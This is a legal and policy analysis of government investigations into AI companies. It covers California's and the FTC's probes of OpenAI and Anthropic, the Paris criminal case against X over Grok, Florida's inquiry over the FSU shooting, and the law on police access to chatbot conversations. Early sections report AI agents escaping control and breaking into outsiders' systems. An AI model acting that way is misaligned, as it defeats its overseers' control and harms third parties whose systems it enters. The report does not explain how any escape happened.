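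OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. However, publishing reports is not a substitute for complying with a subpoena, and the lawsuit gives the state a new way to get the records. Once a case is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, and the judge can punish a party that withholds it.

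### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's probe began in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each was more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

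If the companies received the demands the same day, they had until 3 November to file a petition, unless staff extended the deadline. On 26 October, before that deadline, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies, which were not named, had received such demands too (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company.

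### Internal tests against public claims

Consumer law does not generally require a laboratory to test its models, but it does forbid misleading people about the tests. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the agency does not have to prove intent. The FTC's demands cover marketing materials and privacy policies, which show what the companies claimed, and incident and safeguard records, which show whether the claims were true.

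If a company stated on its website that it tests dangerous models in isolated environments, investigators would look for the date of the statement and every earlier internal report on those environments. A report from the previous month describing a route to the internet would be strong evidence of deception. A similar report from the following month would be weak evidence about the original statement, but might show that the company left the statement online after learning it was false. Vague claims, such as a promise to take safety seriously, are much harder to test against documents.

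California relies on this kind of comparison in its complaint against OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while removing safeguards from experimental models and missing signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, which leaves at least 53, or roughly two in three, undisclosed. This gap alone does not prove deception, because the state would have to show that OpenAI's statements led people to think the shorter list was complete or that its controls worked better than they did.

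The penalty could depend more on how a court counts violations than on the number of incidents. California seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, two defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have often counted the people who received a misleading statement, and a million recipients would raise the limit to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually seeks an order to change the company's conduct, sometimes including the deletion of a model, and can fine the company if it later breaches the order.

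Because the law focuses on promises, a company that runs careful tests and publishes detailed commitments gives investigators more to compare than one that does neither. Unfairness charges reduce this advantage for silent companies because such charges depend on substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid. California's public nuisance claim likewise depends on the danger OpenAI created. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, so they can no longer avoid scrutiny by making no promises.

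### Are the investigations selective?

Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The testimony demands arrived on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, and it was the only company the FTC named. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had publicly accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems earlier that month, according to Curi. An investigation can damage a company in this position even if it never leads to a case.

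These facts justify suspicion but do not establish a motive. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in their share-offering documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what the FTC intended. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand on the same day as Anthropic. OpenAI made a similar complaint about California, with Pusateri arguing that Bonta had singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

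The case for investigating is that models from both companies broke into outsiders' systems, and the companies' own reports do not show how many such incidents there were or whether managers ignored warnings. Investigators from both parties have reached this conclusion. All fifteen attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans, while Bonta and James are Democrats. Partisanship alone is therefore unlikely to explain the state cases, though this does not rule out a partisan motive at the FTC.

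If other laboratories had similar incidents, the FTC could answer the accusation that it is being selective by sending them comparable demands, as it has said it will. If it questions only companies that have quarrelled with the White House, Anthropic's warning will look much stronger. A company could also argue that officials were using a subpoena to punish its speech, but it would still need to explain why its models broke into other people's computers.

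## Criminal searches and seizures at AI companies

A civil subpoena leaves the company to search its own files. California's attorney general complained that OpenAI had responded to one with little more than blog posts. Criminal investigators can arrive unannounced and search the files themselves. They can also question managers as suspects and, in serious cases, arrest them.

Criminal investigators have more power than regulators over documents but less power to make people answer questions. A suspect in a French, British or American criminal case may refuse to answer, whereas anyone who misses a compulsory interview with Ofcom without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

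### How the Paris case grew

The French investigation of X began before the scandal over Grok, with two complaints about X's algorithm. Parquet de Paris (2025), a statement from the Paris prosecutor's office, reports that the office's cybercrime section received them on 12 January 2025, one from a member of parliament and the other from a senior official at a public institution. Both alleged that the algorithm was being used for foreign interference. After consulting researchers, the prosecutors gave the case to the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, on 9 July. They suspected X as a company, and individuals not named in the statement, of tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data, in both cases as an organised group.

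That month the prosecutors asked for access to X's recommendation engine and data on users' posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). X publicly refused. Under *Article 60-1* of the Code of Criminal Procedure, as published by French Business Law, prosecutors and police can require any person or organisation likely to hold relevant information to hand it over, including data from a computer system. Article 77-1-1 extends this power to preliminary investigations, the early stage that a prosecutor directs. The fine for not answering is €3,750, or €18,750 for a company, so a compulsory request does little against a rich company that decides to resist.

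The prosecutors then found that X had changed its tool for detecting child sexual abuse images. X reports such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house. Its reports for France fell by 81.4% between June and October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk's X Offices in France*. In November the prosecutors added complicity in possessing and distributing such images to the case. The fall in reports does not prove complicity, because X may have made an honest mistake with the new tool. The engineers' test results and messages from that summer would show whether anyone noticed the drop and what they did about it.

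Further complaints concerned Grok's Holocaust denial and its sexual deepfakes of real people. By February 2026, investigators needed records of at least three systems: the recommendation algorithm, the detection tool and the chatbot.

### The search of 3 February 2026

The gendarmerie's cyber unit searched X's Paris office on 3 February with Europol, the EU's police agency, present (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Europol sent an analyst to help, according to a news report on LexisNexis. X denied wrongdoing and called the search "law enforcement theater".

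In a preliminary investigation, Article 76 requires the occupant's written consent to a search. Without it, a liberty and custody judge, who rules on coercive measures, can authorise the search if the suspected offence is punishable by at least three years in prison. Given its reaction, X probably did not consent, so a judge presumably authorised this search.

The three-year threshold affects which AI cases can lead to a search. It was set at five years until a reform that Ministère de la Justice (2019) explains to prosecutors. Holocaust denial carries at most one year in prison, so Grok's post about Auschwitz could not have justified the search by itself. Publishing a sexual deepfake online carries three years, which meets the current threshold but not the old one. Distributing child sexual abuse images as an organised group carries up to ten years, so the prosecutors did not have to rely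 on the deepfakes.

*Article 56* lets officers seize papers, computer data and other objects during a search. They can take a computer away or copy its contents in front of the people attending the search, and they may keep those people there for as long as the work strictly requires. If the data is illegal to possess, as child sexual abuse images are, the prosecutor can order officers to erase the company's version after copying it. *Article 56-1-1* requires officers to seal a document and send it to a judge if the occupant objects that it is confidential advice from a lawyer.

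Article 57-1 lets officers also search data on other systems that they can reach from a computer in the office. They can require anyone who knows the passwords or security measures to reveal them, though the fine for refusing is again €3,750. If officers already know that the data is on a server abroad, they must comply with the international agreements that govern access to it. The wording leaves them more freedom when they do not know where the data is, which is common with cloud storage.

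### Musk's absence

On the day of the search, the prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the "de facto and de jure" managers of X at the time of the events. They also called X employees as witnesses for that week. In a French voluntary interview, suspects learn what offence the police are investigating and may leave at any time. French law makes a company criminally liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so evidence of what the two managers knew could count against X as well as against them.

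Neither appeared. They had no obligation to attend, according to Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026), and prosecutors said their absence would not stop the investigation. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, saw little reason for them to go and risk arrest.

The same cybercrime section had more success with Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, which had ignored French requests for information. Police arrested Durov when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024. But Durov is a French citizen and had come to France, while Musk is an American with his government's support and could stay away. Uren also thinks the case against X is weaker, because Telegram let large criminal markets flourish while X enforces its rules, if imperfectly. Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that X's managers knowingly assisted crimes.

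### The reported American refusal

Most of the records that the Paris investigators want, and the people who wrote them, are probably in the United States. In March, the prosecutors sent two alerts to American authorities, one of them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They suggested that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, as Petrequin (2026) reports in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*.

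Shortly before the interviews, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help the French investigation. In a letter, the department reportedly called France's requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding" and argued that France was using criminal law to regulate public debate in a way that conflicted with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

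The Paris prosecutors told Reuters that they knew of no such letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence (Sultan and Hummel, in *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). Both accounts could be true, because countries usually exchange such requests through their justice ministries and a reply could have reached the French ministry before the prosecutors saw it. The ministry did not answer Reuters' questions.

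The prosecutors' statements give some support to the American complaint that France is regulating through prosecution. In February they called their approach "constructive" and said they aimed to make X comply with French law, which is how a regulator would describe its work. The free-speech objection is strong against the accusations of Holocaust denial and algorithmic bias, but weak against the accusation of spreading child sexual abuse images, which is also a serious crime in the United States.

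France could therefore try a narrower request. An American judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign investigation only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison if committed in the United States. Complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images could meet this requirement, but Holocaust denial could not. Even for a narrow request, the Justice Department must be willing to go to court, and the treaty between the two countries allows refusals to protect essential national interests.

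### Investigating judges take over

On 6 May the prosecutors applied for a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge, and they announced it the next day (Parquet de Paris (2026)). The new list contained nine offences, up from seven in February. Three were new: unlawfully collecting personal data, processing it without adequate security, and violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence. The prosecutors may have added these because of what officers found in the Paris office, but they did not give a reason in their statement. They described the alleged Holocaust denial as "facilitated" by Grok, which treats the chatbot as a tool and leaves the judges to establish which person or company committed the offence.

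The judges have stronger powers than the prosecutors had. Under Articles 92 to 99-5 of the code, they can search premises without the occupant's consent or another judge's authorisation. The judges must look for evidence in the suspects' favour as well as against them. They can place someone under formal investigation if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in the offence, and that person's lawyers can then read the case file.

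The prosecutors requested this step against Musk, Yaccarino and the three companies. Other EU countries can execute a French arrest warrant, so one against Musk could restrict his travel in Europe. France can also try defendants in their absence.

By late August the judges had apparently not acted on the request. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September. Her public advocacy does not bind the judges, who make the decision, but it may help Musk's lawyers argue that the case is political.

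### What a branch office contains

The two prosecutors' statements of 2026 do not list what officers took from X's Paris office. Branch offices of American technology companies mostly employ people who sell advertising, deal with governments or handle legal questions. Their computers hold emails, chat messages, contracts and complaints from French users and officials. The messages can be useful evidence. If a Paris employee forwarded a complaint about the Auschwitz post to engineers in California, the date would show when the company learned of the problem, and the reply might show how seriously the company took it.

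A branch office is much less likely than headquarters to hold the conversation database, old system prompts or the source code and its change history, let alone model weights. Article 57-1 allows officers to access whatever the local employees' accounts can access. A content moderator in Paris might be able to look up individual posts but not inspect or change the filters. If headquarters notices the search and cuts off the accounts, officers have only what is stored on the office's machines and what they have already copied.

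Investigators who cannot get records from the United States can test Grok, collect public posts, and interview former employees who live in Europe. They can also ask Ireland to search X's Dublin office without involving the US government. That office may have more staff with access to internal systems than the French one, but xAI's engineers in the United States would still have the records closest to decisions about Grok.

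### Searches in Britain

British police usually apply for a search warrant under section 8 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A justice of the peace must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an indictable offence, meaning one serious enough for a Crown Court trial, and that the premises contain relevant evidence likely to be of substantial value. Police must also show why they need a warrant, for example because the company would not let them in or a warning would give staff time to destroy the evidence. They have three months to use it.

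Records that a business holds in confidence have extra protection. Police normally have to apply to a more senior judge, a circuit judge, and first try less intrusive methods if these could work. A search for users' conversation logs would probably need this procedure. A search for staff messages about a filter might not, because these are the company's own records and it doesn't hold them in confidence for anyone else.

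Like Ofcom's officials, police can demand electronic information that is accessible from the premises. The main difficulty is often the amount of information. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 500,000 messages would need 58 days without a break to read them all.

The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 allows police to seize material in bulk and sift it later. Under section 50, they may remove a computer or copy its entire contents if they cannot reasonably separate the relevant files on the spot. They must leave a written notice, examine the material as soon as practicable, and return whatever the warrant did not entitle them to take, unless they cannot separate it from the rest. The company can ask a Crown Court judge to order the return of seized material. For an AI company, whether investigators keep evidence of a second offence they did not know about when they obtained the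 warrant can depend on the sift.

British investigators have the same problem as the French when a company keeps its records abroad. In *R (KBR Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office's power to demand documents did not cover records that an American company held outside the UK. The office, which investigates major fraud and bribery, had to rely on cooperation between governments.

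### Grand juries and warrants in the United States

American prosecutors have the easiest access to most of the leading Western AI laboratories because the companies' headquarters, engineers and executives are in the United States. To search a company's offices, they must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to believe the offices contain evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment also requires the warrant to describe what agents may take. A court is more likely to approve a request for messages about image filters between November and January than one for every file on the company's servers. Federal agents normally have 14 days to search. As in Britain, they may take or copy whole storage devices and look for the relevant files afterwards.

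When an established company is the target, prosecutors often begin with a grand jury subpoena. A federal grand jury is 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name for documents or testimony, without first showing probable cause. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a company objecting to a subpoena as irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that the records would help the investigation. Meeting that standard is at least as hard as defeating a demand from the FTC.

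Witnesses before a federal grand jury testify under oath without their lawyers in the room, although they can step outside to consult them. Jurors and prosecutors must keep the proceedings secret, but witnesses generally need not. An AI company could therefore be the target of a grand jury investigation for months without the public knowing.

A grand jury can also obtain foreign records from a company within the court's jurisdiction. In the early 1980s, a grand jury subpoenaed the Bank of Nova Scotia's Miami branch for records held in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy laws restricted their release. An American court fined the Canadian bank $25,000 a day for its delay, totaling $1,825,000, and a federal appeals court upheld the fine in 1984. The French authorities also have a local branch office within reach, but they can fine a company at most €18,750 for not answering a request.

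Prosecutors who expect staff to delete messages can ask for a warrant instead of a subpoena. Employees who delete records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, which gives them a personal reason to comply.

### Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI

Florida opened the first publicly known criminal investigation by an American state into whether an AI company shares responsibility for a killing. On 21 April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). The gunman killed two people and injured at least five. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), prosecutors' first review of the suspect's chat logs found that he had asked ChatGPT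 which gun and ammunition to use and when to find more people on campus.

OpenAI said that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it identified an account probably belonging to the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, and volunteered the information to law enforcement (WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). A year later, the suspect's ChatGPT conversations became the basis for a criminal investigation of the company.

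The state's prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI for policies rather than further conversations. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists what they wanted:

- All policies and training materials, from March 2024 to 17 April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes, with the date of each change
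- Organisational charts and lists of every employee working on ChatGPT, for 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025, the day of the shooting
- OpenAI's public statements and media releases about the shooting

The dated policies would let prosecutors establish which rules applied when Ikner was using ChatGPT, and the staff lists would help them identify whom to question about those rules. But the subpoena does not ask for test results, system prompts or internal messages. The records could show, for example, that OpenAI had no rule for reporting a planned shooting, but not whether anyone had warned that the company needed one.

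Uthmeier's legal theory is that OpenAI aided the crime. Under Florida law, someone who helps another person commit a crime is as responsible as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face a murder charge. But Florida courts require the helper to have intended the crime, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent. That would be difficult if, as OpenAI says, it identified the suspect's ChatGPT account only after the shooting.

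The requested records would better fit a manslaughter charge based on "culpable negligence", which in Florida means roughly a reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would need evidence that managers knew ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to people planning violence and left it unchanged. They would also have to show that the chatbot's answers contributed to the deaths, although Ikner could have found much of the same information elsewhere. Uthmeier said he was considering whether the corporation could be criminally liable, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

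Florida's civil lawsuit against OpenAI has moved faster than its criminal investigation. In September the state filed again to restrict the company's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In the lawsuit, Florida can seek the test results and internal messages that its criminal subpoena did not request. If they contain evidence of a crime, prosecutors may be able to use it, although American courts object when a government brings a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution.

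## Police and prosecutors' demands for users' conversations

Florida's prosecutors had read the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT before they began to investigate OpenAI. At that stage OpenAI was only a witness with records about someone else, as most AI companies are when the police contact them. Investigators want one user's prompts, answers and account details, and the user often can't object because they don't know about the request.

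### The American rules

The main federal rules are in the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to control access to email and other data that companies hold for their customers. Investigators need stronger grounds for more revealing data:

- With a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, they can get a user's name, address, payment method, login times and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection).
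- With a court order, they can get other records about the account, such as which model the user chose. A judge must find specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
- With a warrant, they can get the content, meaning what the user typed and what the model answered. A judge must find probable cause, as for a search of a company's offices.

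The Act itself lets investigators obtain some content, including messages more than 180 days old, with a subpoena or court order if they notify the user. But a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for a customer's stored email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since. OpenAI's (2026) policy on requests from American authorities requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" for content. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes xAI's policy as more ambiguous because it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

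Agents send this kind of warrant to the company rather than raiding it, and the company's staff find the user's data and return a copy. The Act also forbids providers from volunteering the content of customers' communications, except in cases such as life-threatening emergencies.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act covers "electronic communication services", which let users send or receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. Congress had email and rented computing power in mind. A chatbot resembles both, but its users exchange messages only with the company's machines.

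Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, thinks the Act applies, and cites the surveillance law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the legislative history that a prompt is the content of a communication even if no second person receives it. Pfefferkorn adds that for over 20 years American courts have treated a browser's exchange with a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer answers, as with a chatbot.

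The best counter-argument comes from the rules on remote computing services. These protect content only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer, and a company that trains its models on conversations also uses them for its own purposes. Prosecutors could similarly argue under the Constitution that users have no privacy in chats that a company trains on. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) quotes Diggs, a former US attorney, on this possible claim. The *Warshak* court rejected a similar claim about email, holding that a provider's ability to read messages does not by itself end the customer's expectation of privacy.

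The case for coverage is stronger, at least for a chatbot that saves its users' conversations. Federal law requires the same two kinds of provider to report child sexual abuse images they discover. OpenAI and Anthropic both file such reports, which lends the case some support, although a company could also file them voluntarily.

If the Act did not apply, neither would its ban on volunteering content, and a company could give police a user's conversations whenever its own terms and other privacy laws allowed. If the Act does apply, civil agencies have trouble obtaining conversations because they generally cannot get warrants. A company under FTC investigation could argue that the Act prevents it from handing over conversations without the users' consent, even when those conversations are evidence against the company.

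### The Maine warrant and later cases

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, in the Maine case *U.S. v. Hoehner*. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The agents gave those to OpenAI and asked whose account they came from. They also asked for the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data.

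OpenAI replied to the Department of Homeland Security's request with a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* noted that the prompts apparently had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. They were useful only because they could connect an anonymous administrator to an account with a name and a payment card.

The agent cited the Stored Communications Act in the affidavit supporting the warrant. That suggests the government thinks the Act covers OpenAI, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The FBI has since used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts from xAI's Grok. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is not public.

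In other cases, the conversations have been evidence of the crime itself. When federal prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, they cited an image of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to create months earlier. Such evidence is easy to overrate, because a prompt can come from curiosity, fiction writing or a bad joke as well as from intent. The evidence is stronger when the prompt matches what the suspect later did, as the questions about guns and busy times on campus allegedly did in Florida. If investigators have a warrant for a suspect's phone and can unlock it, they can often read the saved conversations there without asking the company.

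### Reverse demands

Police use reverse demands to find out whose data matches a given criterion, whereas an ordinary warrant covers the data of someone they already suspect. They have asked Google for everyone who searched for a particular phrase, or everyone whose phone was near a crime scene (a "geofence" warrant). The equivalent for a chatbot would be a demand for every account that typed a given prompt.

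Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the Maine warrant as a reverse search because OpenAI had to identify an unknown user from prompts. The warrant was much narrower than most reverse demands because the agents already suspected one person and supplied two long answers as well as a prompt. A model's wording is partly random, so a long answer is almost unique.

A short prompt, by contrast, could match many accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of the Maine case. If one in a million of them had typed the same question about a poison, a reverse demand would return 800 accounts. Even if the poisoner was among them, the chance that any particular account was the right one would be about 0.1%. Police would also have the names of the other users, such as novelists, worried parents and students.

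Such demands can spread quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI's policy, which requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", offers less protection, because the Maine case shows that the company can find an account from its text, and a court could order it to do so again.

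### What *Chatrie* decided

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The case arose from the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. Police obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the building from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after. Google first supplied anonymous data, police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

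The Court held that police carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. It rejected the government's arguments that a couple of hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the information. The second rejection matters because, under the "third-party doctrine", people generally have no constitutional privacy protection for records they hand to a business, such as bank records.

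*Chatrie* concerned location data, so lower courts will have to decide how far it applies to chatbots. But the Court compared a user's location history to emails, documents and photographs that people store on Google's servers and still regard as their own. Chatbot conversations resemble those files at least as closely as location history does, since users write them and can reopen them. After *Chatrie*, police almost certainly need a warrant to compel a company to produce prompts, even if the Stored Communications Act does not cover the company. The digital rights group EFF also argues that police need a warrant for prompts, and that the warrant must be specific.

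The Court left open whether a geofence warrant can be valid. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that lower courts must first decide whether this warrant had probable cause and described its target precisely enough. Those are also the hardest questions for reverse demands over prompts. The Maine warrant would probably pass because the agents had reason to suspect the one person they were looking for. A warrant for 800 accounts whose users asked the same question would be much harder to defend, since police would have no particular reason to suspect 799 of them.

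Winning that argument may not help a defendant. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found the warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Until courts set clear rules, users are best protected when a company challenges a demand before complying.

### What the companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. The table gives the number received and the number in which the company disclosed data:

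| Company and period | Type of request | Received | Answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Account data | 57 | 43 | 75% |
| | Content | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Account data | 224 | 146 | 65% |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Account data | 20 | 7 | 35% |
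| | Content | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | n/a |

OpenAI answered a larger share of requests for content than of requests for names and payment details in late 2025, probably because a judge had usually reviewed the content requests first. It disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests, which police make without a court's approval. Anthropic received too few requests for its percentages to mean much, and had received none in the first half of 2025.

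The 62 content requests that OpenAI answered in late 2025 covered 84 accounts, an average of about 1.4 per request. If police had been using broad reverse demands successfully, the average would be far higher.

Police and prosecutors' demands for user data are growing quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but does not give the share OpenAI answered. The total of 794 is two and a half times the total for the previous six months and eleven times the total for late 2024. These counts exclude American national security demands, which the law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 such demands for the second half of 2025.

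The companies send the authorities far more information on their own initiative than in response to requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic made 15,079, according to its transparency hub (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also referred over 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A user's conversation is therefore much more likely to reach the authorities because the company's own systems flagged it than because police asked for it.

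### The CLOUD Act and the UK–US agreement

The Stored Communications Act generally prevents American providers from giving content directly to foreign police. Lawyers call it a "blocking statute" for this reason, and GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes it as a continuing obstacle for European investigators. They have had to send requests through the US government under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the route that reportedly failed in the Paris case against X. If a court ruled that the Act did not cover chatbots, the ruling would weaken users' protection in the United States and also remove this barrier for foreign police.

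Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft refused to hand over emails it stored in Dublin. The act requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. An American warrant could therefore reach a European's ChatGPT conversations, even on servers in Europe, if OpenAI's American company controls them.

The CLOUD Act also allows the US government to sign agreements that lift the block for countries whose legal protections it accepts. The first, with Britain, took effect in October 2022. A British judge can make an overseas production order for stored data, and the UK authorities send the order straight to the American company. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the British authorities may not target Americans or people in the United States. The agreement covers companies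 that give the public a way to communicate, or to process or store data, by computer. A chatbot fits that description much more easily than it fits the terms of the 1986 Act.

OpenAI serves British users from its American company, so British police need the agreement to get a suspect's ChatGPT prompts quickly. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI Ireland instead. The US Justice Department told Congress that British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests under the agreement in its first two years, nearly all of them for wiretaps, while American authorities had made 63.

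The EU and the United States are still negotiating a similar agreement, according to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026).

### The European Production Order

Within the EU, an authority in one country can now send an order for data directly to a company in another. The e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026. To use its main tool, the European Production Order, the authority sends a standard certificate to the provider's designated office or legal representative in the EU. The provider must then supply the data, wherever it is stored.

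The rules depend on the type of data, much as they do in the United States:

| Data about a chatbot user | United States | European Production Order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge, for any crime |
| IP addresses, to identify the user | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge, for any crime |
| Login times | Subpoena | Judge, for more serious crimes |
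| Other usage records | Court order | Judge, for more serious crimes |
| Prompts and answers | Warrant | Judge, for more serious crimes |

The more serious crimes are those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus certain offences such as hacking, payment fraud, child sexual abuse and terrorism. Holocaust denial falls below that threshold in France, so a French judge could not use an order to obtain the prompts a user typed to make Grok deny the Holocaust. The EU rules protect login times more than American law does, but they protect prompts no more than login times. An order for prompts must be necessary and proportionate, and national law must allow such an order in a similar domestic case, but the judge does not need American-style probable cause.

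The provider normally has ten days to deliver the data, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. For prompts and usage records, the issuing authority must also notify an authority in the country where the provider has its office, unless the crime took place in the issuing country and the user lives there. The notified authority can refuse the order on grounds such as legal privilege, press freedom, or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. In an emergency it has 96 hours to object, but the police already have the data by then, so it can only restrict how they use it.

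A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €200 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. That gives a French judge much more leverage than the €18,750 fine for companies under the ordinary French procedure. But the order must normally identify a user or account, so it is poorly suited to obtaining a company's own system prompts or staff messages. It also covers only data the provider holds when the order arrives, and the provider does not have to decrypt anything.

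The system started before all its parts were ready. Salgado and colleagues found in the summer that many member states had not yet passed the laws requiring companies to designate an office or representative, so authorities might not know where to send an order. Ireland has passed its law, and its authority for these orders is the Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

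### Whether the EU definition covers chatbots

The Regulation applies to telecoms and messaging companies, domain name services, and online services that let users communicate with each other. It also applies to online services that store or process data on users' behalf, "provided that the storage of data is a defining component of the service" (text reproduced in EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*).

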